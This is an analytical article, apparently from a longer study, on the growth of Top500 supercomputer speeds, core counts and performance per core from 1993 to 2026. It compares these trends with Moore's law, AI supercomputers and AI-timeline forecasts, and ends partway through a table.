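The average age of a machine on the list was long about 7.6 months. It doubled to more than 15 months between 2008 and 2013, according to The Next Platform. Turnover and time on the list are closely linked. If every list has the same number of new machines, the average stay in years is

0.5 × 500 / (new machines per list)

With 190 new machines per list, as was typical until 2012, a machine stays on the Top500 for an average of 16 months. Benhari and colleagues count about 100 new machines a year since 2020, or 50 per list, which gives an average stay of five years.

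Low turnover slows growth at the bottom of the list, but it may not be a separate cause. Slow progress also leads to low turnover, because owners have less reason to replace a machine when new ones are only slightly better.

Growth in the speed of the No. 1 machine has slowed since 2013, mainly because each new leader has brought a smaller increase. From 1993 to 2013, a new machine took over the November No. 1 position every 1.8 years on average, and the top speed rose 3.1-fold with each change. Since then, the position has changed hands every 2.2 years on average, and the top speed has doubled each time. The longer intervals between leaders account for about a quarter of the slowdown.

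### The November 2026 list

The November 2026 list had only 27 new machines, a record low. If every list had so few, the average machine would stay for more than nine years. The largest newcomer, South Korea's Hanggang, entered in 12th place, and the top ten did not change. The combined speed of all 500 machines grew by only 4.4 percent in six months, according to Tom's Hardware. At that rate, it would double in eight years.

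Slow growth on one list is poor evidence of another break in the trend. In November 2019, the top ten was also unchanged, and the list's total performance had grown by only 6 percent in six months. The Next Platform suggested at the time that some buyers were waiting to see how the first exascale machines performed. Within six months, Fugaku had almost tripled the top speed and the total had risen by a third. The November 2020 list set a record for the fewest new machines, and TOP500 described the growth curve as flattening, but the total doubled every 24 months over the next six years.

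The shortage of components probably caused the current pause, but growth has continued lower down the list. In six months, the speed of the 50th machine rose by 12 percent and the speed needed to enter the list by 7.3 percent. According to TOP500, quoted in ITPro, the list reflects "a mature phase in the current deployment cycle", and the next change at the top depends on when a new generation of large machines is ready.

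It will take at least two more years of No. 1 results to show whether growth has slowed again. If LineShine still leads in November 2027 at its present speed, that speed will be half what the 2013–2026 trend predicts, just inside the range in which 95 percent of new points should fall if the trend continues. If no faster machine has arrived by November 2028, the top speed will be about a third of the predicted value and clearly outside that range.

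## Why core counts fit less well than performance

The number of cores in leading supercomputers has grown more slowly and much less steadily than their performance. In the Plymouth study, core counts doubled every 22 months with an R-squared of 0.845, while Rmax doubled every 13 months with an R-squared of 0.98. Domaille and colleagues concluded that core counts are less strongly correlated with computing power than Rmax or Rpeak. Their R-squared cannot show this, because it measures how closely core counts follow the date, not how closely they follow computing power.

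### Cores and performance per core

A machine's performance is its number of cores multiplied by its average performance per core, so the logarithms add up:

ln Rmax = ln(cores) + ln(Rmax / cores)

The least-squares formula multiplies each logarithm by a weight that depends only on the dates, then adds up the results. If an analyst fits all three quantities to the same machines, the slopes therefore add up exactly, however much the points scatter. The Plymouth students did not fit a line for performance per core, but its slope follows from the two lines that they did fit:

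0.05349 − 0.03129 = 0.02220 a month

Performance per core therefore doubled every 31.2 months, or grew 1.31-fold a year.

The doublings of core count and of performance per core in a given time add up to the doublings of Rmax. In 20 years on the fitted lines, core counts doubled 10.8 times and performance per core 7.7 times, which makes 18.5 doublings of Rmax. On a logarithmic scale, extra cores supplied 58 percent of the growth. The doubling times cannot be added in the same way, because 22.15 and 31.2 months sum to 53 months, four times the doubling time of Rmax.

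### Faster machines with fewer cores

The list ranks machines by Rmax, so the top speed never falls when a new machine takes the lead, but the core count can. The table gives the core count of each November's No. 1 machine, or its processor count in the early years.

| November | No. 1 system | Cores | Gigaflop/s per core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Numerical Wind Tunnel | 140 | 0.89 |
| 1994, 1995 | Numerical Wind Tunnel | 140 | 1.22 |
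| 1996 | CP-PACS | 2,048 | 0.18 |
| 1997, 1998 | ASCI Red | 9,152 | 0.15 |
| 1999 | ASCI Red | 9,632 | 0.25 |
| 2000 | ASCI White | 8,192 | 0.60 |
| 2001 | ASCI White | 8,192 | 0.88 |
| 2002, 2003 | Earth Simulator | 5,120 | 7.0 |
| 2004 | BlueGene/L | 32,768 | 2.2 |
| 2005, 2006 | BlueGene/L | 131,072 | 2.1 |
| 2007 | BlueGene/L | 212,992 | 2.2 |
| 2008 | Roadrunner | 129,600 | 8.5 |
| 2009 | Jaguar | 224,162 | 7.8 |
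| 2010 | Tianhe-1A | 186,368 | 13.8 |
| 2011 | K computer | 705,024 | 14.9 |
| 2012 | Titan | 560,640 | 31.4 |
| 2013, 2014, 2015 | Tianhe-2 | 3,120,000 | 10.9 |
| 2016, 2017 | Sunway TaihuLight | 10,649,600 | 8.7 |
| 2018 | Summit | 2,397,824 | 59.8 |
| 2019 | Summit | 2,414,592 | 61.5 |
| 2020, 2021 | Fugaku | 7,630,848 | 57.9 |
| 2022 | Frontier | 8,730,112 | 126 |
| 2023 | Frontier | 8,699,904 | 137 |
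| 2024 | El Capitan | 11,039,616 | 158 |
| 2025 | El Capitan | 11,340,000 | 160 |
| 2026 | LineShine | 13,789,440 | 159 |

The counts come from the lists and from pages on individual machines, such as TOP500's *ASCI Red*. The count for the Numerical Wind Tunnel is uncertain. TOP500 gives it 140 processors on every list up to 1995, but according to TOP500's history of the No. 1 machines, it regained first place in 1994 after an upgrade to 167.

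The core count fell at 6 of the 17 changes of leader. The Earth Simulator had 5,120 processors, fewer than ASCI White's 8,192, but was five times as fast. According to Strohmaier, Summit replaced Sunway TaihuLight as leader in June 2018 with 2,282,544 cores, barely a fifth as many. The November series does not show another large drop, because Titan's predecessor, Sequoia, led only in June 2012. Sequoia had 1,572,864 cores, nearly three times as many as Titan.

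The Plymouth study used the top three machines. Their speeds are usually fairly close because the list ranks machines by speed, but their core counts vary widely even within a single list. In June 1994, the first machine was 2.4 times as fast as the third. TOP500 gives the core counts of the top three as 3,680, 140 and 1,056, so the largest was 26 times the smallest.

A high core count does not guarantee a high rank. Japan's Gyoukou had the most cores on the November 2017 list, 19.86 million, but ranked fourth. Khan and colleagues calculated the correlation between core count and Rmax among each year's machines. It averaged 0.95 from 2013 to 2016 and 0.66 in 2017 and 2018. They suggest that the spread of machines with accelerators weakened it.

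A few giant machines may account for much of that drop. If Khan and colleagues used raw values rather than logarithms, the largest machines had most of the weight in the fit. Up to 2016, the No. 1 machine also had the most cores. Then Gyoukou joined the list with more cores than the No. 1 machine, and Summit later took first place with far fewer cores than TaihuLight.

### What the list counts as a core

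The unit has changed. The list originally reported processors, which caused no confusion while each chip had a single core. Kogge and Resnick explain that the term became fuzzy once manufacturers put several cores on a chip, and that the list switched to core counts in November 2008. TOP500 still describes the figure as "Number of processors (Cores)", and its website now shows the old processor counts under the heading "Cores" as well.

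Early supercomputers used processors of very different speeds. The Numerical Wind Tunnel and the Earth Simulator had vector processors, which were far more powerful than the microprocessors in most of their rivals. In June 1994, the leader, Intel's Paragon, used 3,680 microprocessors to beat the Wind Tunnel's 140 vector processors by 16 percent, so each Wind Tunnel processor was about 23 times as fast as one of the Paragon's. On the June 1997 list, the Wind Tunnel, by then with 167 processors, was just ahead of a Hitachi machine with 1,024, which made each of its processors about 6 times as fast as one of Hitachi's.

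Cores are harder to count in graphics processors (GPUs), because their many small arithmetic units do not work independently. The units are arranged in groups, typically of 16 to 48 when Kogge and Resnick wrote in 2013, and each group follows a common sequence of instructions. Kogge and Resnick therefore count each group, which the chipmaker Nvidia calls a streaming multiprocessor, as one core. The list does the same, according to The Next Platform.

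Titan is built from 18,688 identical units, called nodes, and has 560,640 cores, or 30 per node. Each node contains a 16-core conventional processor and one GPU, so the GPU counts as 14 cores. Each of Summit's nodes has 44 conventional cores and six GPUs. Khan and colleagues report that 2,196,480 of Summit's 2,397,824 cores are in the GPUs, which is 80 cores per GPU.

Nvidia calls each of the 64 main arithmetic units in one of these multiprocessors a "CUDA core", so it advertises 5,120 cores for each of Summit's GPUs instead of 80. By that definition, Summit would have about 141 million cores, ten times as many as LineShine, with no change in its speed.

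Even by the list's own definition of a core, a GPU core usually does much more arithmetic than a conventional one. In November 2023, according to TOP500, Microsoft's GPU-based Eagle ranked above Fugaku, which uses conventional processors, even though Eagle had 1,123,200 cores and Fugaku had 7,630,848. Eagle's performance per core was almost nine times as high.

However, the difference in performance per core between designs is not fixed. LineShine has no accelerators, but its performance per core is almost identical to that of El Capitan, whose core count includes both conventional and GPU cores. LineShine's cores are unusually powerful for a conventional processor, as each can perform 128 operations per cycle.

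The share of Top500 machines with accelerators also rose, from 28 percent in November 2018, according to Khan and colleagues, to 58 percent by November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. A trend in core counts therefore reflects both larger machines and changes in what a typical core can do.

### More cores or faster cores

Core counts have also grown in bursts, because manufacturers have made machines faster in different ways at different times. The table divides the No. 1 series into four periods and gives the factor by which each quantity changed.

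| November lists | Rmax | Cores | Performance per core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 to 1997 | 10.7 | 65 | 0.16 |
| 1997 to 2003 | 27 | 0.56 | 48 |
| 2003 to 2013 | 944 | 609 | 1.55 |
| 2013 to 2026 | 65 | 4.4 | 15 |

Rmax grew between 1.7-fold and 2.0-fold a year in each of the first three periods, but the source of the growth changed from one period to the next. Between 1993 and 1997, large numbers of microprocessors replaced a few vector processors, so core counts rose sharply while performance per core fell. Over the next six years, the leader's core count nearly halved, and all the growth came from faster processors. The leader's core count then rose 609-fold in a decade. Other dates would give a milder contrast, because the second period ends and the third begins with the Earth Simulator, which had few but powerful processors.

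The pause in core counts is the limit of about 10,000 processors that Feitelson called "a sort of glass ceiling". He rejected the obvious explanation, cost, because large clusters of ordinary computers had become much cheaper than machines like the Earth Simulator, which cost about $350 million, and still did not exceed the limit. He thought the main obstacle was management, since operators had to find and replace faulty parts and the system software had to schedule work across thousands of processors. He also considered the possibility that most programs could not use so many processors effectively, except on very regular problems.

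Feitelson found that, well below the ceiling, the smallest number of microprocessors needed to make the list doubled every three years. He predicted that machines would exceed the ceiling, and pointed to IBM's plans for BlueGene/L, with 65,536 nodes. Its designers made it easier to manage by running a stripped-down operating system on each node and using processors together in large blocks. BlueGene/L passed the ceiling in November 2004 with 32,768 cores, and a year later it had 131,072. Its cores were less than a third as fast as the Earth Simulator's processors.

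The change in 2004 involved many machines, not just one. Kogge and Resnick compared growth before and after that year, mainly using the ten fastest machines on each list.

| Growth factor per year | Before 2004 | After 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Rmax | about 1.8 | about 1.8 |
| Clock rate | about 1.4 | about 1.0 |
| Cores per socket | 1.0 | about 1.3 |
| Largest core count | about 1.0 | 1.67 |
| Operations per cycle, whole machine | 1.25 to 1.5 | up to about 2 |

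Rmax is the clock rate multiplied by the operations the whole machine completes per cycle. Before 2004, both grew, and growth factors of 1.4 and 1.3, for example, multiply to 1.8. After 2004, all the growth came from operations per cycle, which increased because machines had more cores and, especially in machines with GPUs, because each core did more arithmetic per cycle.

This change is not visible in a chart of Rmax. Performance kept growing at nearly the same rate because core counts began to rise rapidly just as clock rates stopped rising. A single line therefore fits Rmax well for 1993–2013, but it fits core counts less well because they surged, leveled off and surged again.

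### Slower growth and wider scatter

Slower growth and wider scatter both lower R-squared. Rearranging the formula for a straight trend, R² = b²V / (b²V + σ²), gives the ratio of unexplained to explained variation:

(1 − R²) / R² = σ² / (b²V)

This ratio is 0.183 for the Plymouth core counts and 0.0208 for Rmax, so it is 8.8 times as large for cores. The variance of the dates, V, is the same for both. The slope for Rmax is 1.71 times as steep, which accounts for a factor of 1.71², or 2.9. The remaining factor of 3.0 must come from the residual variance, σ². Slower growth and wider scatter therefore contribute about equally to the poorer fit for core counts.

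Changing one of them at a time gives the same answer:

| | R-squared |
|---|---|
| Core counts | 0.845 |
| Core counts with the slope of Rmax | 0.941 |
| Core counts with the scatter of Rmax | 0.943 |
| Rmax | 0.980 |

Half of the gap in fit comes from the slower growth of core counts, which is no reason to doubt that they grew exponentially. But core counts do scatter more around their trend. Their residuals have a standard deviation of 0.97 in the natural logarithm, or a factor of 2.65, compared with 0.56, or a factor of 1.75, for Rmax.

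The two standard deviations also reveal something about performance per core. For every machine, the residual for Rmax is the sum of the residuals for core count and for performance per core. If the last two were unrelated, Rmax would scatter more widely than core counts, since it would combine both sources of variation. It scatters less, so they must partly cancel. Their correlation has to be at least as strong as

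−√(1 − 0.56² / 0.97²) = −0.82

Machines with unusually many cores for their date therefore had unusually slow cores. This makes sense if a laboratory with a fixed budget and power supply can choose between many simple cores and fewer powerful ones. Much of the scatter in core counts then comes from this design choice and has little effect on the machine's speed.

### The No. 1 machines from 1993 to 2026

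For the No. 1 machines on all 34 November lists, the fitted core count doubles every 23.9 months (0.502 doublings a year), with an R-squared of 0.915. Setting the Wind Tunnel's count to 167 processors in 1994 and 1995 changes the doubling time only to 24.0 months. Leaving out the lists from 2004 to 2011, when multicore chips were spreading, changes it to 23.6 months.

The R-squared for Rmax over the same years is 0.983. The R-squared for core counts is lower, again because they grew more slowly and scatter more widely around the fitted line. If core counts had either the same slope as Rmax or the same scatter, their R-squared would be about 0.96.

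The fit is less useful than an R-squared of 0.915 suggests. Core counts typically differ from the line by a factor of 2.8. TaihuLight had almost six times as many cores as the line predicts for 2016, and LineShine has less than a quarter of the 59 million predicted for 2026. Separate fits before and after the 2013 slowdown show how much the growth rate has changed:

| | 1993–2026 | 1993–2013 | 2013–2026 |
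|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of Rmax (months) | 15.3 | 12.9 | 22.5 |
| Doubling time of core counts (months) | 23.9 | 19.1 | 80 |
| Doubling time of performance per core (months) | 42 | 40 | 31 |
| R-squared for core counts | 0.915 | 0.897 | 0.45 |

Since 2013, performance per core has grown slightly faster than before, so slower growth in core counts accounts for the whole slowdown in Rmax. Strohmaier and colleagues found a similar pattern in processor sockets near the bottom of the list after 2008.

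The recent doubling time for core counts is very uncertain. The fit has an R-squared of 0.45, and the ordinary 95 percent interval runs from about 4 to 22 years. Starting one year earlier, with Titan, shortens the doubling time of core counts from 80 to 58 months and lengthens that of performance per core from 31 to 37 months. With the earlier start, core counts still account for most of the slowdown, but the apparent acceleration in performance per core nearly disappears.

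Some of the slower growth in core counts is also due to a change of design. Tianhe-2 and TaihuLight, which led the first five November lists of this period, had very large numbers of relatively weak cores. In Tianhe-2, 2,736,000 of the 3,120,000 cores were in coprocessors, according to TOP500 (2015). Summit, the next system to lead the list, had much more powerful cores, and was 54 percent faster than TaihuLight with 77 percent fewer of them.

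### Uses of a core-count doubling time

The growth of core counts matters most to programmers, who have to divide their work into enough independent pieces to keep every core busy. This meant 1,024 pieces on the CM-5 in 1993 and means nearly 14 million on LineShine. If a program using all of LineShine spends one second on a step that only one core can perform, the idle time of the other cores adds up to 160 days of work for a single core.

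Limited memory per core makes the task harder. Kogge and Resnick found that memory per core grew more than 1.5-fold a year from 2000 to 2004 and then stopped growing or shrank. Most of the leading machines that Khan and colleagues studied from 2009 to 2018 had around 1 gigabyte per core, and LineShine has about 0.94. Programmers have therefore had to split problems into more and more pieces without getting more memory for each.

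Even for this purpose, core counts are an incomplete measure, because each core can perform many operations at once. Kogge (2014), in *Reading the Tea-Leaves*, argued that the number of operations per cycle across a whole machine determines how hard the machine is to program, and put the requirement at tens of millions. LineShine completes about 1.4 billion operations per cycle on Linpack, compared with about 1,900 for the CM-5. From the CM-5 to LineShine, operations per cycle doubled every 20 months and core counts every 29 months, so core counts understate how much parallelism software has had to find.

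A core-count trend is a poor basis for forecasting speed. Among the No. 1 machines since 2013, performance per core has ranged from 8.7 to 160 gigaflop/s, so even a forecaster who knew a future machine's exact core count could be wrong about its speed by a factor of ten. Core count and speed are much more closely related within a single design. Between 2004 and 2007, IBM expanded BlueGene/L from 32,768 to 212,992 cores, a 6.5-fold increase, and its Rmax rose 6.8-fold.

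## Comparison with Moore's law and with AI supercomputers

Writers on supercomputing often compare growth in Top500 performance with Moore's law, usually to show that supercomputers have improved faster than ordinary chips. Whether they have depends on the years compared and on which of the three statements called Moore's law the writer means.

### Three versions of Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year. He expected this to continue for at least ten years, reaching about 65,000 components by 1975. In 1975 he predicted that the pace would slow to a doubling about every two years. A third version, in which performance doubles every 18 months, is usually credited to the Intel executive David House, who expected transistors to become faster as well as more numerous.

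| What doubles | Doubling time (months) | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Components per chip (1965 version) | 12 | 1,024-fold |
| Speed of the No. 1 supercomputer, 1993–2013 | 13 | about 600-fold |
| Chip performance (18-month version) | 18 | about 100-fold |
| Speed of the No. 1 supercomputer, 2013–2026 | 22.5 | about 40-fold |
| Components per chip (1975 version) | 24 | 32-fold |

From 1993 to 2013, the performance of the No. 1 machines grew faster than the 18-month and two-year versions of Moore's law, but not faster than the original one-year version. Since 2013, it has grown more slowly than the 18-month version. It seems to have grown slightly faster than the two-year version, but the ordinary 95 percent interval for its doubling time, 20.2 to 25.4 months, includes 24 months. The endpoint method gives a doubling time of 25.9 months, which would be slightly slower than the two-year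 version.

Only the 18-month version of Moore's law describes performance, and it applies to a single chip. Supercomputers can also get faster by using more chips. In the new machines that Strohmaier and colleagues studied, speed per processor socket doubled every 22.4 months, close to Moore's two-year pace. Until 2008, growing numbers of chips made the performance of whole machines increase much faster than that.

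The comparison with Moore's law also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues conclude that progress in Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors has surpassed Moore's law. They found doubling times of 17 months at 16 bits, 20 months at 32 bits and, depending on the group of chips, 25 to 45 months at 64 bits. Only the 16-bit figure beats the 18-month version of Moore's law, by one month. At 64 bits, the precision that Linpack requires, progress was slower than even the two-year version.

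### Being above the line and growing faster than it

Khan and colleagues charted the speeds of the No. 1 machines against the 18-month version of Moore's law. Their line starts at the speed of the CM-5, the leader in June 1993, and doubles every 18 months. Every No. 1 machine since 1997 has been above this line.

It would be easy to conclude that supercomputers are still improving faster than Moore's law, but a machine's position above the line reflects all the growth since 1993, not the current rate. If m is the number of months since June 1993 and y is the top speed in gigaflop/s, the lead over the line is

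lead = y / (59.7 × 2^(m/18))

The lead widens when the top speed doubles in less than 18 months and shrinks when doubling takes longer. In June 2013 (m = 240), the line had doubled 13.3 times and stood at 0.616 petaflop/s. Tianhe-2 ran at 33.9 petaflop/s, 55 times as fast.

| List | No. 1 system | Speed (petaflop/s) | 18-month line (petaflop/s) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | CM-5 | 0.0000597 | 0.0000597 | 1 |
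| November 1997 | ASCI Red | 0.00134 | 0.00046 | 2.9 |
| November 2008 | Roadrunner | 1.105 | 0.074 | 15 |
| June 2013 | Tianhe-2 | 33.9 | 0.616 | 55 |
| November 2020 | Fugaku | 442 | 19.0 | 23 |
| November 2026 | LineShine | 2,198 | 304 | 7.2 |

Khan and colleagues put Tianhe-2's lead at almost 100-fold, which does not fit their own line. Their figure for Summit in 2018, 18-fold, does.

Between June 2013 and November 2026, the line rose 492-fold and the top speed 65-fold, so the top speed's lead over the line shrank from a factor of 55 to about 7. The top speed stayed above the line throughout, even though it grew more slowly. If the top speed kept doubling every 22.5 months from LineShine onwards, the line would need another 21 years to catch up.

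The choice of starting machine also determines whether machines fall above or below the line. If the line started at Tianhe-2 in June 2013 instead of at the CM-5, every later No. 1 machine would be below it. The slopes would be the same in both charts, so comparing doubling times for a stated period is more informative than comparing positions.

### The growth of AI supercomputers

The machines that companies use to train AI models have grown much faster than the Top500's leaders. The main study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), covers about 500 machines, with data from company announcements, news reports and the Top500 itself. It estimates the growth rate from a log-linear fit to 57 machines that started operating between January 2019 and February 2025. Each was among the world's ten fastest by theoretical 16-bit speed when it started operating.

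The speed of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year (90 percent interval 2.4 to 2.7), doubling every nine months. The number of chips per machine and the speed of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year, which together account for this growth (1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56). The 16-bit speed of chips in general grew more slowly, by 1.38-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues think this is because the leading machines mostly use the best chips available.

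The nine-month doubling time describes the top ten machines, and the performance of the single largest machine grew more slowly. The paper lists Summit as the largest in 2019, with a theoretical 16-bit speed of 3.46 exaflop/s, and xAI's Colossus as the largest in March 2025, with 198 exaflop/s. That is a 57-fold increase, while growth of 2.5-fold a year would have produced almost 300-fold. Summit was far above the trend for its time, as were several other large machines from 2017 and 2018, which the fit leaves out because the data before 2019 are too sparse.

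A regression on the seven dates for which the study names the largest machine gives a doubling time of 13.6 months. Excluding Colossus raises it to 19.5 months. The fit to the top ten is less sensitive to any single machine, but it is not the right figure to compare with a Top500 trend based only on No. 1 machines.

More recent data show faster growth. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity in a single AI data centre had grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same theoretical speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The record rose from 80,000 in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026.

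That trend is much less certain than a Top500 fit, because it covers less than two years and rests on only ten records. Most of the capacities are also estimates, based on a site's power supply and the efficiency of the chips its owner usually buys. The researchers estimated the power supply from satellite images, permits and public statements. To see how much errors in the data matter, they randomly altered the data 1,000 times and refitted the line each time. The middle 90 percent of the growth rates ran from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, or doubling times of 10 to 5 months.

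The current record-holder is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1.5 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Pilz and colleagues had extrapolated their trend to about 1 million by June 2027. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one is based on 8-bit arithmetic and the other on 16-bit, and a data centre does not always run as a single machine. Growth will probably be uneven, as it is on the Top500. In June, Epoch AI expected that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and that growth would then return to the trend.

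### Why the two trends differ

Different machines, periods and measures produce a wide range of doubling times:

| Series | Period | Growth factor per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top500 No. 1, measured speed at 64 bits | 2019–2025 | 1.49 | 20.7 |
| Largest AI supercomputer, theoretical speed at 16 bits | 2019–2025 | 1.84 | 13.6 |
| Leading public AI supercomputers, 16 bits | 2019–2025 | 1.9 | 13.0 |
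| Top ten AI supercomputers, 16 bits | 2019–2025 | 2.5 | 9.1 |
| Leading company AI supercomputers, 16 bits | 2019–2025 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| Largest AI data centre, 8 bits | 2024–2026 | 3.3 | 7.0 |

The first two rows come from regressions on the November lists and on the seven dates mentioned above. The rest are published growth factors converted to doubling times in months.

Pilz and colleagues compare the 2.5-fold annual growth they found for AI supercomputers with 1.45-fold annual growth on the Top500. The Top500 figure follows from an incorrect doubling time of 1.87 years in Benhari and colleagues, but by coincidence it is almost exactly right for 2013–2026. Pilz and colleagues are therefore right that AI supercomputers have grown much faster, and the gap for recent years is about as large as they thought.

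The most obvious explanation is the change of measure. AI training works well with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and since 2017 Nvidia's data-centre chips have contained special units for such arithmetic. The choice of measure can change how two machines compare. Microsoft's Eagle is 1.3 times as fast as Fugaku on Linpack, but Pilz and colleagues estimate that its theoretical 8-bit speed is almost seven times Fugaku's, because Fugaku has no chips built for low precision.

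Yet the choice of performance measure explains little of the difference in growth since 2019. Between Summit and El Capitan, which appear in both records, theoretical 16-bit speed rose about 13-fold and measured Linpack speed about 12-fold. Both machines had chips with fast low-precision units, so the switch to such units did not add to the growth between them. The switch would matter much more in a comparison that started before 2017.

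Ownership made a larger difference. Speeds grew 2.7-fold a year among the leading company-owned machines and 1.9-fold among those owned by governments and universities, a difference that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.022). El Capitan, the fastest machine on the Top500 in March 2025, had 22 percent of the 16-bit speed of Colossus, which was not on the list because companies rarely submit their AI machines. Pilz and colleagues estimate that El Capitan cost $600 million and Colossus $7 billion.

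Spending on the leading AI supercomputers grew 1.9-fold a year. If their speed grew 2.5-fold a year, speed per dollar grew only 1.3-fold, and larger budgets accounted for 70 percent of the growth in speed on a logarithmic scale. Government budgets for supercomputers rose far more slowly.

The same contrast appears in electricity use. In this table, growth in power consumption and growth in speed per watt add up to growth in speed:

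| Doublings per year | Top500 No. 1, 2013–2026 | Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Power consumption | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Speed per watt | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Speed | 0.46 | 1.32 |

The figures in the AI column do not add up exactly because each comes from a separate regression. Even so, speed per watt improved at nearly the same rate in both groups, so almost all of the difference in speed growth comes from power. Summit, the largest AI machine in 2019, needed 13 megawatts, while Colossus needed about 300. AI companies have paid for far larger power supplies rather than finding a way around the limits that slowed the Top500 after 2013.

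Pilz and colleagues also expect power to limit the AI trend. If the trend continued to June 2030, the leading machine would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They consider the chips and the money attainable but doubt that a single site could get so much electricity.

Incomplete data might account for some of the measured growth. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and about half of the machines behind the 25 largest training runs. These gaps bias the growth rate only if coverage of the leading machines changed over time. If the leading machines of 2019 were twice as fast as those in the data, and this error shrank steadily to nothing by 2025, the true doubling time would be 10.3 months instead of 9.1, still half that of the Top500's No. 1 machines.

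### Doubling times in AI forecasts

Forecasters have long used hardware trends to estimate when advanced AI might arrive. A common approach is to estimate the human brain's computing performance and project when computers will match it. Bostrom (1998) used this approach in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* as part of a case for superhuman AI in the first third of this century. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil also based AI timelines on estimates of the brain's computing performance.

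Such forecasts are sensitive to the doubling time. If hardware has to become 1,000 times as fast, which takes ten doublings, the wait is 10 years at a doubling time of 12 months, 15 years at 18 months and 19 years at 22.5 months. The uncertainty about the brain's computing power is often larger still, and each factor of ten in that estimate moves the date by 3.3 years at a doubling time of 12 months and by 6.2 years at 22.5 months.

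In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated the computing speed needed to simulate an entire human brain at several levels of detail, then extrapolated supercomputer performance to find the earliest date for each. A simulation of the brain's network of firing neurons would need about 10¹⁸ flop/s, which they expected in 2019. One that included the electrical behaviour of individual parts of each neuron would need about 10²² flop/s, which they expected in 2033.

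The second simulation needs 10,000 times the speed of the first, or 13.3 doublings, and the dates are 14 years apart. This implies a doubling time of 12.6 months, close to the Top500's before 2013. At the later doubling time of 22.5 months, the same increase would take 25 years.

The speed of the largest machine is the right quantity for this question, because the date depends on when a fast enough machine exists, whatever it costs. The Top500's No. 1 series is a reasonable source if the simulation needs 64-bit arithmetic and runs about as efficiently as Linpack. If lower precision is enough, the largest AI data centres are a better guide.

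A simulation that spends most of its time passing messages between neurons may need a measure other than Linpack speed. AI Impacts estimated the brain's performance in TEPS, the unit of the Graph500's network test, and the best results on that test have improved much more slowly than Linpack speeds. But AI Impacts points out that engineers could design special hardware for AI, in which case forecasts based on general-purpose computers would give dates that are too late.

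### Price-performance and spending

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published a forecast of when somebody will be able to afford to train a "transformative" AI, one that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra used six comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020. Another part of the forecast projects how much computation a developer could buy each year. According to Epoch AI, its three inputs are better algorithms, cheaper computing and a greater willingness to spend.

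The computation that a developer can buy is

computation = dollars spent × operations per dollar

Cotra's central assumptions were that operations per dollar would double about every 2.5 years and spending about every 2 years after 2025, with both levelling off later. Together, these rates give 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 doublings a year, so affordable computation doubles every 13.3 months, not counting improvements in algorithms.

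That is very close to the Top500's doubling time of 13 months before 2013, but the Top500 figure would be the wrong input for operations per dollar. The speed of the No. 1 machine has grown partly because buyers spent more, and the forecast already has a separate term for spending. Using 13 months instead of 2.5 years for operations per dollar would count part of the growth in spending twice. Under the model's assumptions, the forecast of affordable computation would be 38 times too high after ten years.

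Data on what chips cost are a better source. Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. From 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar grew 49 percent a year, a doubling time of 1.7 years (90 percent interval, 1.4 to 2.3). To keep the switch to lower precision from exaggerating the growth, Epoch AI multiplied each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one.

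This estimate, like any single line fitted to a short series, depends heavily on the period it covers. Performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A forecast based on the first six quarters would have shown almost no progress. If the jump to Blackwell was exceptional, extrapolating from only the last six would greatly overestimate future growth.

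The 1.7 years, or 20 months, is fairly close to the Top500's recent doubling time of 22.5 months. When budgets for the leading machines rise slowly, most of the growth in speed must come from better value for money, so the two rates should be similar. But they did not match before 2013, and they would stop matching if governments began to spend much more on supercomputers.

In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, Cotra focused mostly on how much computation transformative AI would need. She spent relatively little time on hardware prices, algorithms and spending, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, and these later proved to be a weak point. A 2025 analysis by John Crox, reported in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found that she had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with gains from better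 algorithms.

### Training compute

Some forecasts need the total computation that goes into a single AI model, known as training compute. It depends on the machine and on how long the developer uses it:

training compute = theoretical speed × share of that speed achieved × training time

Pilz and colleagues assume that training runs achieve 40 percent of the theoretical speed. At that rate, a 100-day run on Colossus would perform about 6.8 × 10²⁶ operations.

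Training compute for the largest models has grown faster than the speed of the largest machines. Pilz and colleagues cite growth in training compute of 4.2-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. The speed of the largest company-owned machines, measured at whichever precision was fastest, grew 3.0-fold a year, and training runs became 1.4 times longer each year, which multiplies to 4.2. Runs cannot keep lengthening at this rate indefinitely, since the largest would last 16 months by 2030.

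According to Epoch AI's latest figure, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, it grows about 3,100-fold in five years, compared with 243-fold at the growth rate of the largest company-owned machines and only 6-fold at the Top500's recent rate. A Top500 doubling time is therefore a much worse proxy for growth in training compute than for growth in price-performance.

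| Question | Quantity needed | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
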